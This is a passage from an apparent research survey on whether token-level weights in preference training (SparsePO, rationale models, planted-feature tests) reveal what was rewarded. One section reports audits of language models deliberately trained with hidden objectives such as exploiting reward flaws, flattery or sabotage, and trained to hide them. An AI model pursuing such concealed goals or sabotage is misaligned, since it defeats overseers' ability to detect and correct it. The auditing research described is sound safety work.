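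Better performance would not necessarily reveal it either. Pruthi and colleagues also trained models to translate from English to German while steering attention away from the English words that matched each German word. With mild pressure, the share of attention on the matching words fell from 20.6% to 7.0%, close to the 5.9% they would get if attention were spread equally over all the words. The translation score fell only from 24.4 to 23.7, while models with equal attention scored 18.5. Attention evidently helped the models learn even when it was no longer concentrated on the words a reader would expect.

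AttentionPO's weights can explain a preference label only if the attention influences the judging model's verdict and that verdict matches the label. Developers can test the first condition by removing the attention, and they can easily check the second for every pair. If the model preferred the rejected response, its attention can hardly show why the annotator preferred the other one. Even when the verdict matches the label, a Llama model may have favored a response for its layout while GPT-4 favored it for its honesty. Telling these apart requires changing the layout and the honesty separately and running both judges again.

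## Models trained to select their own evidence

SparsePO's mask comes from a small network trained to lower the preference loss, so experiments on attention and saliency apply to it only indirectly. A closer precedent is the rationale model, in which one network selects words from a text and another predicts a label from those words alone. Researchers designed these models so that the selected words would explain the prediction, but later found several ways this can fail.

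### Selecting words and predicting from them

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a selector and a predictor together on beer reviews, without marking which words were the right ones to select. For each word $t$ of a review $x$, the selector sets $z_t$ to 1 to keep the word or 0 to drop it. The predictor reads only the kept words and estimates the reviewer's rating $y$. If its estimate is $\hat y(z,x)$, the cost of a selection is

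$$\lVert \hat y(z,x)-y\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|.$$

The $\lambda_1$ term penalises every kept word, and the $\lambda_2$ term penalises every switch between keeping and dropping, which favours whole phrases. Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$, so three neighbouring words in the middle of a review add a penalty of $7\lambda_1$, while three scattered words add $15\lambda_1$. A long review has too many possible selections to try them all, so they sampled a few at a time and made those with lower total loss more probable. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) later made the mask differentiable, so training can adjust it without this kind of sampling.

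The reviewers rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate separately, and other annotators marked which sentences in 994 reviews discussed each aspect. The methods selected about 14% of the words for appearance and 7% each for smell and palate. The table shows how many of the selected words fell in a sentence about the right aspect.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale model | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
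| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |

In the beer reviews that Lei and colleagues used, the ratings of any two aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%. Beers with a good smell, for example, also tended to have a good palate. The researchers expected this to confuse the model, so before training they selected, for each aspect, a subset of reviews in which the ratings were less correlated. Preference datasets in which better answers are also longer have the same problem, but developers can't correct it this way because a preference label doesn't rate each aspect separately.

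Unlike attention, rationale models guarantee that the dropped words can't affect what the predictor does with the kept ones, because the predictor never receives them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), who built the *ERASER* benchmark for such explanations, therefore treated these selections as faithful by construction and measured only how well they agreed with human choices.

### A code in place of evidence

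The guarantee doesn't cover the selector, which reads the whole text. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a selector that keeps one comma when a text is negative and one full stop when it is positive. The predictor then only needs to learn which mark goes with which label.

Two short reviews might read "Dark brown, with a thick head." and "Pale yellow, with no head." The informative selections are "thick head" and "no head", which each incur a penalty of $6\lambda_1$. Selecting only the full stop at the end of the first review incurs $3\lambda_1$, and selecting only the comma in the second incurs $5\lambda_1$. If the selector can already tell good reviews from bad ones, this punctuation code predicts the ratings just as well with a smaller penalty, so the penalties meant to make selections readable favour the code.

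Yu, Chang and colleagues call this degeneration in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), and looked for it in the model of Lei and colleagues. They used passages about a beer's appearance, with a good-or-bad label instead of a rating. In a favourable passage that mentioned a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", the model selected only the beer's colour, and colour words were common in its other selections. Yu and colleagues think the selector used some colours to signal a good label and others to signal a bad one. The model was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 82.3% for one that read the whole passage. Drinkers may care about colour, so the selections alone don't prove there was a code. But the earlier precision measure would not have detected one, since it counts any colour word in a sentence about appearance as correct.

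A more informative test is to predict the label from the words the selector left out. Yu and colleagues ran this test on a balanced version of the same task, where a model given the whole text was 87.1% accurate.

| Selector | Accuracy from the selected words | Accuracy from the remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues' model | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Selector that also receives a predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
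| The same, with a penalty on informative leftovers | 85.3% | 73.6% |

Removing the words chosen by the selector with a predicted label did less damage than removing random words, so the chosen words can hardly have been the main evidence. Checking only the chosen words misses this problem and makes the selector look almost perfect. Yu and colleagues add a third network that tries to predict the label from the unselected words, and they penalize the selector when that network succeeds. This helped a good deal, although the label could still be predicted correctly from the unselected words nearly three quarters of the time.

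Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found an extreme case in images of handwritten digits. The L2X method selected a single pixel from each image, and its predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel of a handwritten 7 doesn't distinguish it from a 1, but L2X can encode the digit in the position of the pixel it selects. Jethani and colleagues also proved that when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution under this kind of objective never selects more than one feature.

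To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on random selections that kept each feature with a probability of one half. These selections don't depend on the label, so the evaluator can't learn the selector's code from them. Its accuracy was 11.4%, about chance, when it was given the single pixels that L2X selected. Their method, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random selections too. REAL-X's selections gave 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X.

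A selector can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. A blood test for heart damage might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. A selector can read the blood test and select the relevant image, and the predictor can infer the test result from which image it receives. The blood test would never appear in the explanation. On three artificial datasets built this way, L2X selected the deciding feature between 24% and 62% of the time, whereas REAL-X always selected it. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than most of the other methods tested.

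### Later remedies

Codes can persist because the two networks adapt to each other. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls one version of this problem "interlocking". Once the predictor has adapted to poor selections, better ones can initially give worse predictions, so training doesn't move the selector toward them. The paper adds a second predictor that takes the whole text as input, weighted by the selector's attention. *FR* (2022) makes the selector and predictor share one encoder, and claims that this avoids degeneration as long as accuracy is high.

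Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that such measures can still fail, because selection can create a correlation with the label even when the dataset contains none. For example, full stops that are equally common in good and bad reviews carry no information about the label, but if the selector keeps them only in good reviews, they predict it perfectly.

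In one experiment, a selector was trained only to keep about 10% of each review, with no incentive to choose informative words. A predictor trained on these selections was right about 95% of the time on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews was right only about 58% of the time on the same selections, so the selections held little evidence. However, the first predictor did much worse on new reviews. It may have memorised fragments of the training texts, which is a different problem from learning a code that works on any text.

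Their remedy adds an attacker, a network that searches each text for words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned to treat a full stop as a sign of "good", the attacker can select one from a bad review. They train the predictor to give both labels equal probability on the attacker's selections, so that a full stop no longer indicates either label. They report that this method makes better selections than other recent rationale methods on six text datasets and two graph datasets.

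The problem persists in larger models. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which the usual frameworks selected poor evidence when researchers built them from pre-trained language models.

### What readers infer from a selection

Readers can be misled even when there is no code. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a film review that mentions the history of Iran and whose writer was disappointed by the film's length. If the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, it can classify the review on that basis but pass only "disappointed" to the predictor, which then gives the same negative label. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction, but a reader who saw only the highlight would think the model had only misinterpreted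 the word "disappointed".

Jacovi and Goldberg think people read a highlight either as a summary, made before the decision and containing everything the decision depended on, or as evidence gathered afterwards to support it. A rationale model doesn't guarantee that either reading is correct, because the selector may have predicted the label before selecting anything.

Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier to predict a model's decisions from the mask alone, without any words, to test how much the pattern of selection reveals. For the model of Lei and colleagues, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41.4% on news topics, where chance is 25%. For a model whose selector and predictor had been trained separately, it was right 54.2% and 35.4% of the time. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors used the pattern. A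 mask could also reveal the label for an innocent reason, for instance if favourable reviews tend to put their verdict at the end.

They propose reversing the order. The model first decides from the full text, then a selector picks words, and the model must reach the same decision from those words alone. The highlight then shows only that these words support the decision, and other words may have mattered too.

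### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues turned two of these ideas into scores. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted label for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r),$$

where $x\setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because removing it hurts the prediction, and a sufficiency score near 0, because the highlighted words are enough by themselves.

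Suppose a judge gives a 0.90 probability that "Canberra is the capital" is a better response than "Sydney is the capital". The table compares two possible highlights in the first response, using invented probabilities.

| Highlight | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| "capital" | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

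"Canberra" explains this judge's verdict better on both scores. If a longer response named Canberra twice, highlighting only one mention could give a comprehensiveness near 0, because the other mention would remain.

For weights that vary continuously, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the changes in the prediction. On film reviews, this average, called comprehensiveness, was 0.129 for attention and 0.187 for LIME, compared with 0.058 for random rankings. LIME alters the text many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. Attention's ranking was more plausible than LIME's, in that it agreed better with the words people had marked, but removing its top words changed the prediction less.

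Both scores could be computed for importance weights, using PairRM as the model for datasets it labelled. But like other deletion tests, they have the weakness that the model must judge broken text. They can also be high when the selected text is only a code for the label. If a predictor has learned which label a lone full stop stands for, it will give the right label with high confidence, and the sufficiency score will be nearly perfect.

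Retraining the model on the altered text, as in ROAR, fixes the first problem but makes the second worse. According to *Don't be fooled* (2023), a retrained model can learn the label from where the gaps are. Preference pairs would make this very easy. In GAW-PO, for example, only the rejected response has varying weights. If an experimenter deleted the most heavily weighted words, all the gaps would be in the rejected responses, and a retrained reward model could predict every label from the gaps alone. A fair test would have to delete the same share of words from the chosen response.

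An evaluator trained on random selections, such as EVAL-X, avoids that problem, but passing its test is also limited evidence of what the model relied on. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) constructed highlights for film reviews from the statistical association between words and labels. The only information it used about the model was its predicted labels, yet the highlights passed EVAL-X. They probably passed because words typical of favourable reviews indicate a favourable review whether or not the model relied on them.

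### From masks on the input to masks on the loss

SparsePO also trains a mask network jointly with another model, but it uses the mask differently.

| | Rationale model | SparsePO |
|---|---|---|
| What the mask multiplies | The words that the predictor reads | Terms in the preference loss |
| Can the model use a word whose mask is 0? | No | Yes, as context for later words |
| What the mask for a word depends on | The whole text | The prompt and the response up to that word |
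| Direct penalty on large masks | Yes | Only in the dialogue experiments |
| Role after training | Selects words from every new text | None |

The main guarantee of rationale models therefore doesn't apply here. If SparsePO masks "Sydney", the language model still receives the name as input when it computes the probability of "capital". Christopoulou and colleagues discard the mask after training, so it also can't show what the finished model relies on in a new response.

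SparsePO lacks the causes of some of these failures. No predictor reads its selection, so selecting a comma can't pass information to one. The language model always receives the full text, with no words missing. The mask network also can't select the first word of a response based on how the response ends, as a selector that reads the whole text can.

SparsePO's mask network can do the classification itself, just as a selector can. Suppose training has made every word in two four-word responses likelier by the same amount, with a log-ratio of 0.5 each, so the language model favours neither response. With every mask value at 1, $\beta$ at 0.1 and the KL terms left out, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If the mask network assigns 1 to every chosen word and 0 to every rejected word, the margin rises to 0.2 and the loss falls to 0.598. The mask has no upper limit, and with values of 10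 on the chosen words the loss would fall to 0.127.

The mask network can do this without the label of a given pair if it can recognise good responses from the reference model's hidden states, much as a reward model computes a score from its own hidden states. Part of the fall in the loss would then come from the mask, and developers would lose that part when they discarded the mask. If training had instead made all the words less likely, the mask could lower the loss by giving weight to the words in the rejected response and none to those in the chosen one.

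Developers could check for this by measuring how often the margin favours the chosen response on new preference pairs, first with the mask and then with every weight set to 1. They could also repeat Jacovi and Goldberg's test by trying to predict the label from the mask values alone. Christopoulou and colleagues report neither check. Scaling the mask to an average of 1 in each response, as Huang and colleagues do with attention weights, would block the shortcut in the example. When all the log-ratios are equal, such a mask can't change a response's total.

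Scaling would not prevent a form of interlocking. SparsePO's mask tends to grow on words whose probability has already moved in the direction of the label, and a larger mask value then pushes those probabilities harder in the same direction. Chance events early in training could therefore have a lasting effect on the mask, even if other words would have been better evidence. Training several models from different random starting values would show how much the mask depends on such events.

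Punctuation can still carry the preference, though more visibly than in a rationale model. Just as a model can fit the Australian pair through "capital" alone, it could fit a label through the commas and full stops that follow praise or criticism. The heatmap would correctly show which probabilities the loss acted on, but not that the words before the punctuation determined whether those probabilities were raised or lowered.

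The prompt often determines which features of a response matter, but SparsePO's mask covers only the response. A second paragraph is a fault if the user asked for a one-sentence answer, but it may be the reason the response won if the user asked for a detailed explanation. The mask network can use the request, because the hidden states contain information about the prompt. But a heatmap of the mask could highlight the second paragraph in both cases without marking the instruction that made it good or bad.

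## Tests in which the rewarded feature is known in advance

With ordinary preference data, nobody knows which words the annotators rewarded, so there is no known answer to check a heatmap against. Experimenters can create one by planting a feature, which means choosing a word and making the label depend on it. They then train a model and check whether the explanation ranks that word at the top. This test can show whether an explanation identifies the rewarded feature, while randomisation tests show only whether it changes with the model or the labels.

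### Planted words in text classifiers

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted rules in two sets of film reviews and a set of online comments. In the simplest rule, one of two invented tokens determined the label. In a harder rule, that token counted only if another invented token was also present, and in a third, the label depended on the order of two tokens. They inserted the tokens at random positions in randomly chosen texts, labelled these texts by the rule and added them to the original data, making the dataset 20% larger.

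The models trained on the mixed data learned the rules. They were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts labelled by a rule, while models trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time. A faithful explanation therefore had to rank the planted tokens first. The table gives precision for the longer film reviews, meaning the share of the planted tokens that each method ranked at the top. For a single token in a 200-word review, a random ranking would score about 0.005.

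| Method | Recurrent network, one token | Recurrent network, token in context | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Average of the gradient's components | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients, best baseline | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

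Small choices greatly affected the results. The first two rows use the same gradients, but averaging lets positive and negative components cancel. For the recurrent network, gradient times input always found a single planted token but did poorly when the rule needed two.

TI-DPO sums the absolute values of the gradient's components. For BERT, this sum worked as well as the measure in the first row, which is mildly encouraging. But Bastings and colleagues differentiated the classifier's output for the label, and TI-DPO's next-token score has no equivalent of that output.

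### Forcing the model to use the planted feature

A planted feature is the right answer only if the model relies on it. If a hospital's watermark appears on every X-ray that shows cancer, a model could learn the watermark, the signs of cancer or both. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) remove this ambiguity by assigning the labels at random before planting the feature. Nothing in the original data then predicts the new labels, so any model that does much better than chance must be using the feature.

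One experiment gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A recurrent network with attention learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, although they were the only words that could have revealed the label.

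Zhou and colleagues then added a decoy. They split each review in half, and only the articles in one half matched the label. The articles in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received an average of 12.0% of the attention over 11 training runs, and the decoys received about 12.6%. When the informative articles were in the first half, they averaged 15.9%, but with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. One of these models attended only to the informative articles, but retraining usually didn't reproduce this, so a single convincing heatmap could easily have come from a lucky run.

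Rationale models did better, and nearly all of them selected the articles almost perfectly when there were no decoys. Once decoys were added, the kind of rationale model that Lei and colleagues introduced missed some informative articles and selected some uninformative ones. Its predictor could ignore the decoys, so accuracy stayed high even though the explanation was misleading.

Models can also use the absence of a feature. If only positive images have a watermark in one corner, an empty corner is a good reason to predict "negative". Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution to that corner as correct in both classes. Text makes this harder because a missing word has no token to highlight. For example, if annotators reject answers that lack a source, the rejected answer contains no word that should be highlighted.

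### When the user doesn't know what to look for

Unlike the experimenter who planted the feature, a developer looking for a fault usually doesn't know what the feature is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this difference with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. To confirm that a model relied on the planted feature, they added it to images from other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the planted class. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time and normal if it happened less than 10%.

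The researchers compared each saliency map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity on which random images score close to 0. For the X-rays of hands, plain gradients scored 0.65 with a model that relied on the tag and 0.56 with a normal model. The tag stood out whether or not the model used it, so someone who checked only the model that relied on the tag would have overrated the method. The maps were also unreliable for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

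In a study with 200 participants, people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who had not been warned about possible spurious signals gave models that relied on such signals a median rating of 3 with each of three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led people to reject these models decisively. Among participants who had been warned, only those using a method that tests for named concepts gave a median rating of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal signals the user doesn't suspect.

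These results suggest that, as a control for token weights, experimenters should also plant the same word in data where it has no relation to the label. If the word gets the same high weight there, its weight in the main experiment is weak evidence about the preference.

### A reward built from known word scores

A language model trained on feedback has more ways to depart from a planted rule than a classifier, because it learns from the text it generates. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, gave three small models a reward that they could write down word by word. It came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 for extremely negative to +4 for extremely positive. If $V(t)$ is the rating of word $t$, the reward for a text $s$ was

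$$R(s)=\operatorname{clip}\Big(\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{t\in s}V(t),\,-10,\,10\Big),$$

where clipping keeps the total between −10 and 10. "Loved" has a rating of 2.9 and "bad" one of −2.5, so a text with both and no other rated words has a reward of 0.08. This removes the ambiguity of ordinary preference labels, since the experimenters set the contribution of each word themselves.

After reinforcement learning with this reward, Marks and colleagues trained a probe, a simple regression that estimates a word's reward from the model's activations. They built its training data from sentences that differed in one word, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful", and measured how far the activations for the good and bad words were from those for the neutral word.

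| Model | Agreement with VADER's ranking (Kendall's tau) | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 76.4% | 84.2% |
| Regression with random weights | −0.037 | – | – |

Even the probe with the best tau put only about 55% of word pairs in VADER's order. Only the result for Pythia-160m was statistically significant. The probes usually got the sign right but made some striking mistakes. For example, VADER rates "precious" at 2.7, but the probe for GPT-Neo-125m estimated −0.81.

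It is unclear whether the model or the probe was wrong about "precious". Errors were larger for words that the models rarely generated, which would make sense if those words had seldom received feedback. In that case, the reward would include a score that the model never learned. But Marks and colleagues also note that a linear probe may be too simple to recover such fine differences.

The signs are weaker evidence of learning than they look, because the researchers gave the probe positive targets for positive words and negative targets for negative ones, and a language model may distinguish "great" from "awful" before any training on the reward. Their baseline was a regression with random weights. Training the same probe on the model from before reinforcement learning would give a more informative baseline. The same concern applies to their probes of models trained with DPO, which separated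 texts matching the preference from texts opposing it with at least 99.8% accuracy.

In a further experiment, Marks and colleagues switched off internal features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the task. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 for Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 for Pythia-70m, but stayed at 1.43 for GPT-Neo-125m. Some of the features evidently helped the two Pythia models earn the reward, although the effects were small.

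### Audits for deliberately trained objectives

Developers have also planted whole behaviours in language models and asked others to find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the reward, then gave auditing tools to four teams who didn't know the goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. People can do a given audit only once, because they can't forget the answer.

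Sheshadri and colleagues made the exercise repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, agreeing with users who are wrong, or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behaviour in four ways, producing 56 models, and also trained each model not to disclose it. In each run, the agent investigated one model and made ten guesses about its trained behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right.

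With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The training method made as much difference. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had more effective training against confessing. Testing a tool only on the easiest group would therefore have made it look much better than it was.

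Good evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right answer. One tool gave it summaries of test conversations with a model that became more excitable as a conversation went on. The summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Similarly, even if a planted word had the highest importance weight, that might not help a reader who didn't know which of a hundred highlighted words to take seriously.

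Other audits have had higher success rates on smaller sets of models. An agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The three saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

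These audits test what the finished model learned. None shows whether a record of token weights from training would have helped, and Sheshadri and colleagues don't include such a record among the tools they compare.

### The closest tests of token credit

Six searches of preprints, but not the wider web, found no study that scores a preference-training method's token weights against a planted feature, though several come close to doing so.

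*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) plants a token in preference data to test an audit of criteria, which are verbal descriptions of what people prefer. A criterion that merely stood in for the token predicted the labels with a score of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. Among items matched on the token, its score fell to 0.50, while the score for a genuine criterion stayed at 0.59. The audit caught both versions of the planted criterion and flagged none of 112 criteria about quality. It tests whole criteria, so it can't show whether a heatmap marks the right token.

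*SAEPO* (2026) tests token scores directly, but in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. A larger model introduced a single error into each of 304 solutions and corrected a single error in each of 120 others, leaving the other tokens unchanged. On average, the token scores moved in the intended direction, as did the chance of reaching the right answer from the point of the edit. The same model made the edits and, in a separate blind pass, judged whether they had worked, so errors it tends to miss could affect both steps.

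In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), a network learned to score individual tokens from rewards given only to whole sequences. In failed responses, its lowest-scoring token was wrong 62% to 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a random token. Labels on whole responses can therefore yield some information about individual tokens, but far from enough to trust each score. The paper distinguishes this sensitivity to position from "fully interpretable token-level credit assignment".

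The nearest evidence for TIS-DPO's prompted version comes from *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025). It gives an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a prompt with or without a user's preference, such as one for mornings, and then swaps a conflicting concept in the text for a matching one. The differences in log-probability were concentrated in the relevant tokens. This supports comparing two prompts to locate a concept that the prompts mention, but it doesn't show that annotators rewarded that concept.

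### A test for token weights

A direct test could combine these designs. An experimenter would take pairs of responses of about 200 tokens each and toss a coin to decide which response in each pair receives the word "therefore" and which receives "thus". The experimenter would then discard the original label and mark the response with "therefore" as chosen. Because the words are assigned at random, neither quality nor length predicts the new label. Using two words also gives both responses a token to highlight, whereas a rule based on whether one word is present would leave the response without it with no such token.

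As a decoy, one response in each pair also receives "perhaps" and the other "maybe". "Perhaps" appears in the same response as "therefore" in 80% of pairs and as "thus" in the other 20%, so it predicts the label 80% of the time, although the label never depends on it.

The experimenter should also make a second dataset from the same texts, with labels that follow "perhaps" instead. This changes only 20% of the labels but swaps the rule word and the decoy. Weights that ignore the label, such as those of Anisotropic DPO, MaPO and AttentionPO, will be identical in both datasets, so any advantage they give the rule word over the decoy in one becomes an equal disadvantage in the other. They therefore can't pass this part of the test, even if their heatmaps look sensible.

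After training with each method, the experimenter would record how often the planted word has the highest weight in its response, its average rank, and how often it outranks the decoy. GAW-PO assigns varying weights only to rejected responses, so there the relevant words are "thus" and, in most pairs, "maybe". The scores need several baselines:

| Baseline | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Random weights | The score expected by chance, which is 0.5% for the top token of 200 |
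| Position alone | Whether a rule such as TI-DPO's preference for the middle explains the score |
| Word frequency | Whether the weights only pick out rare words |
| Probability under the reference model | Whether the weights only pick out surprising words |
| Log-ratios after ordinary DPO | Whether the weights add anything to what plain training already provides |

The baseline for surprising words matters because an inserted word may not fit its sentence, and Yoon and colleagues found that improbable tokens have large gradients. Having a language model rewrite the sentence around each inserted word would help it fit. Frequency can cause the opposite problem, where the rewarded word gets too little weight. If "therefore" occurs once in half of all 200-token responses, it makes up 0.25% of the tokens. Anisotropic DPO masks tokens whose frequency exceeds 0.2%, so it would mask the one word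 that determines every label. Planting the words in only a fifth of the pairs would bring "therefore" below the threshold.

Importance weights can also change during training, so the result may depend on when the experimenter reads them. In one run of *Se-DPO*, which learns its token credit during training, only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth early on were still there at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The experimenter should therefore save the weights at several points. They should also repeat the training with different random seeds, because attention varied considerably between Zhou and colleagues' runs.

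### Checking what the model learned

The label's rule is known by construction, but the model may still learn the decoy, and a short calculation shows that ordinary DPO would teach it. Let $a$ be $\beta$ times the log-ratio of "therefore" minus that of "thus", and let $b$ be the same quantity for "perhaps" and "maybe". If the other words contribute nothing to the margin, the average loss is

$$-0.8\log\sigma(a+b)-0.2\log\sigma(a-b).$$

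At the start of training, the push on $b$ is 60% as strong as the push on $a$. As training continues, $a$ keeps growing and $b$ settles near $\tfrac12\log 4$, or 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that value of $b$ raises the model's odds of writing "perhaps" instead of "maybe" about a thousandfold, although no label depended on that choice. A mask that kept "therefore" and "thus" and removed the decoys would eliminate the direct push on $b$, so the test could also show whether accurate weights keep the model from learning an unwanted preference.

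The experimenter can measure what the model learned about each planted word by counting how often it writes that word on new prompts. The experimenter could separate the two effects more cleanly by changing one planted word at a time in an otherwise fixed response and recording how the model's implied reward changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses pairs of responses altered in this way to compare how strongly people and reward models respond to superficial features.

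| The weights favour | The model mainly follows | What the weights describe in this test |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | The rule | Both the label and the model |
| The rule | The decoy | The label only |
| The decoy | The decoy | The model only |
| The decoy | The rule | Neither |

A harder version of the test would make the rule depend on the prompt. Training could reward "therefore" when the user asks a question and "thus" when the user gives an instruction. Rewriting a question as an instruction should then reverse the model's choice. A model that had only learned to use "therefore" more often would fail this check.

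### Planted features and real preferences

A planted word is an easy target because it occupies one place, follows an exact rule and is unrelated to the rest of the response. Real annotators reward accuracy, tone and completeness, which involve many words, and they disagree with each other. If a method can't find a single word that determines every label, there is little reason to trust its heatmaps of real preferences. A method that does find the word may still fail on subtler features. Gradient times input failed in this way when Bastings and colleagues used two planted tokens instead of one.

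Planted behaviours in language models have the same weakness. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal representations, which may make that behaviour easier to find than one that emerges diffusely. The sycophancy that Blank and colleagues traced to an entire preference dataset is closer to the diffuse kind.

Experimenters could make the planted features gradually more realistic by moving from a word to a phrase, then to a polite tone, and finally to greater length. At some point, there is no longer a single correct token to identify. If the rule favours the longer response, for example, every extra word contributes and none is special. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar problem with saliency maps, which worked less well for the blurred background than for a tag in one place.

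Real data also come without a known rule. In a planted test, the experimenter knows that "perhaps" is a decoy because they wrote the rule. With human preferences, someone has to decide whether length or formatting is a legitimate reason or an accident of the data, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that preference data alone can't fully settle which features are which. Someone would still have to make that decision even if a method passed every planted test.

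## Examining the preference data and the trained model directly

Researchers have to find out whether length or formatting influenced the labels before they can decide whether it is a legitimate reason for a preference. Token weights mark positions in one response, so they are poorly suited to properties such as length, tone and willingness to refuse, which recur across thousands of pairs. Several post-hoc tools can describe such properties in the preference data or the trained model, and others trace a behaviour back to the training examples that produced it.

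### Features of the preference data

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues look for features that distinguish the two responses in a pair, without choosing the features in advance. They convert each response into a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. People can't interpret the individual numbers, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the differences. An autoencoder is a network that encodes its input and then reconstructs the input from that code. In a sparse autoencoder, only a few entries of the code can be non-zero for any input (*Position*, 2025). Each entry is a feature that ideally corresponds to a single concept, such as the use of emojis.

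Movva and colleagues use 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair. To name a feature, they show GPT-5 five pairs in which it is strongly active and ask what distinguishes the responses. They then estimate its effect on the label with

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(a + b\,z + c\,d),$$

where $z$ is the feature's value, $d$ is the difference in word count, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. Including $d$ separates the feature's effect from that of length. The table gives some of the results.

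| Dataset | Feature of a response | Change in predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, votes by users of a public website | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue data | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 points |

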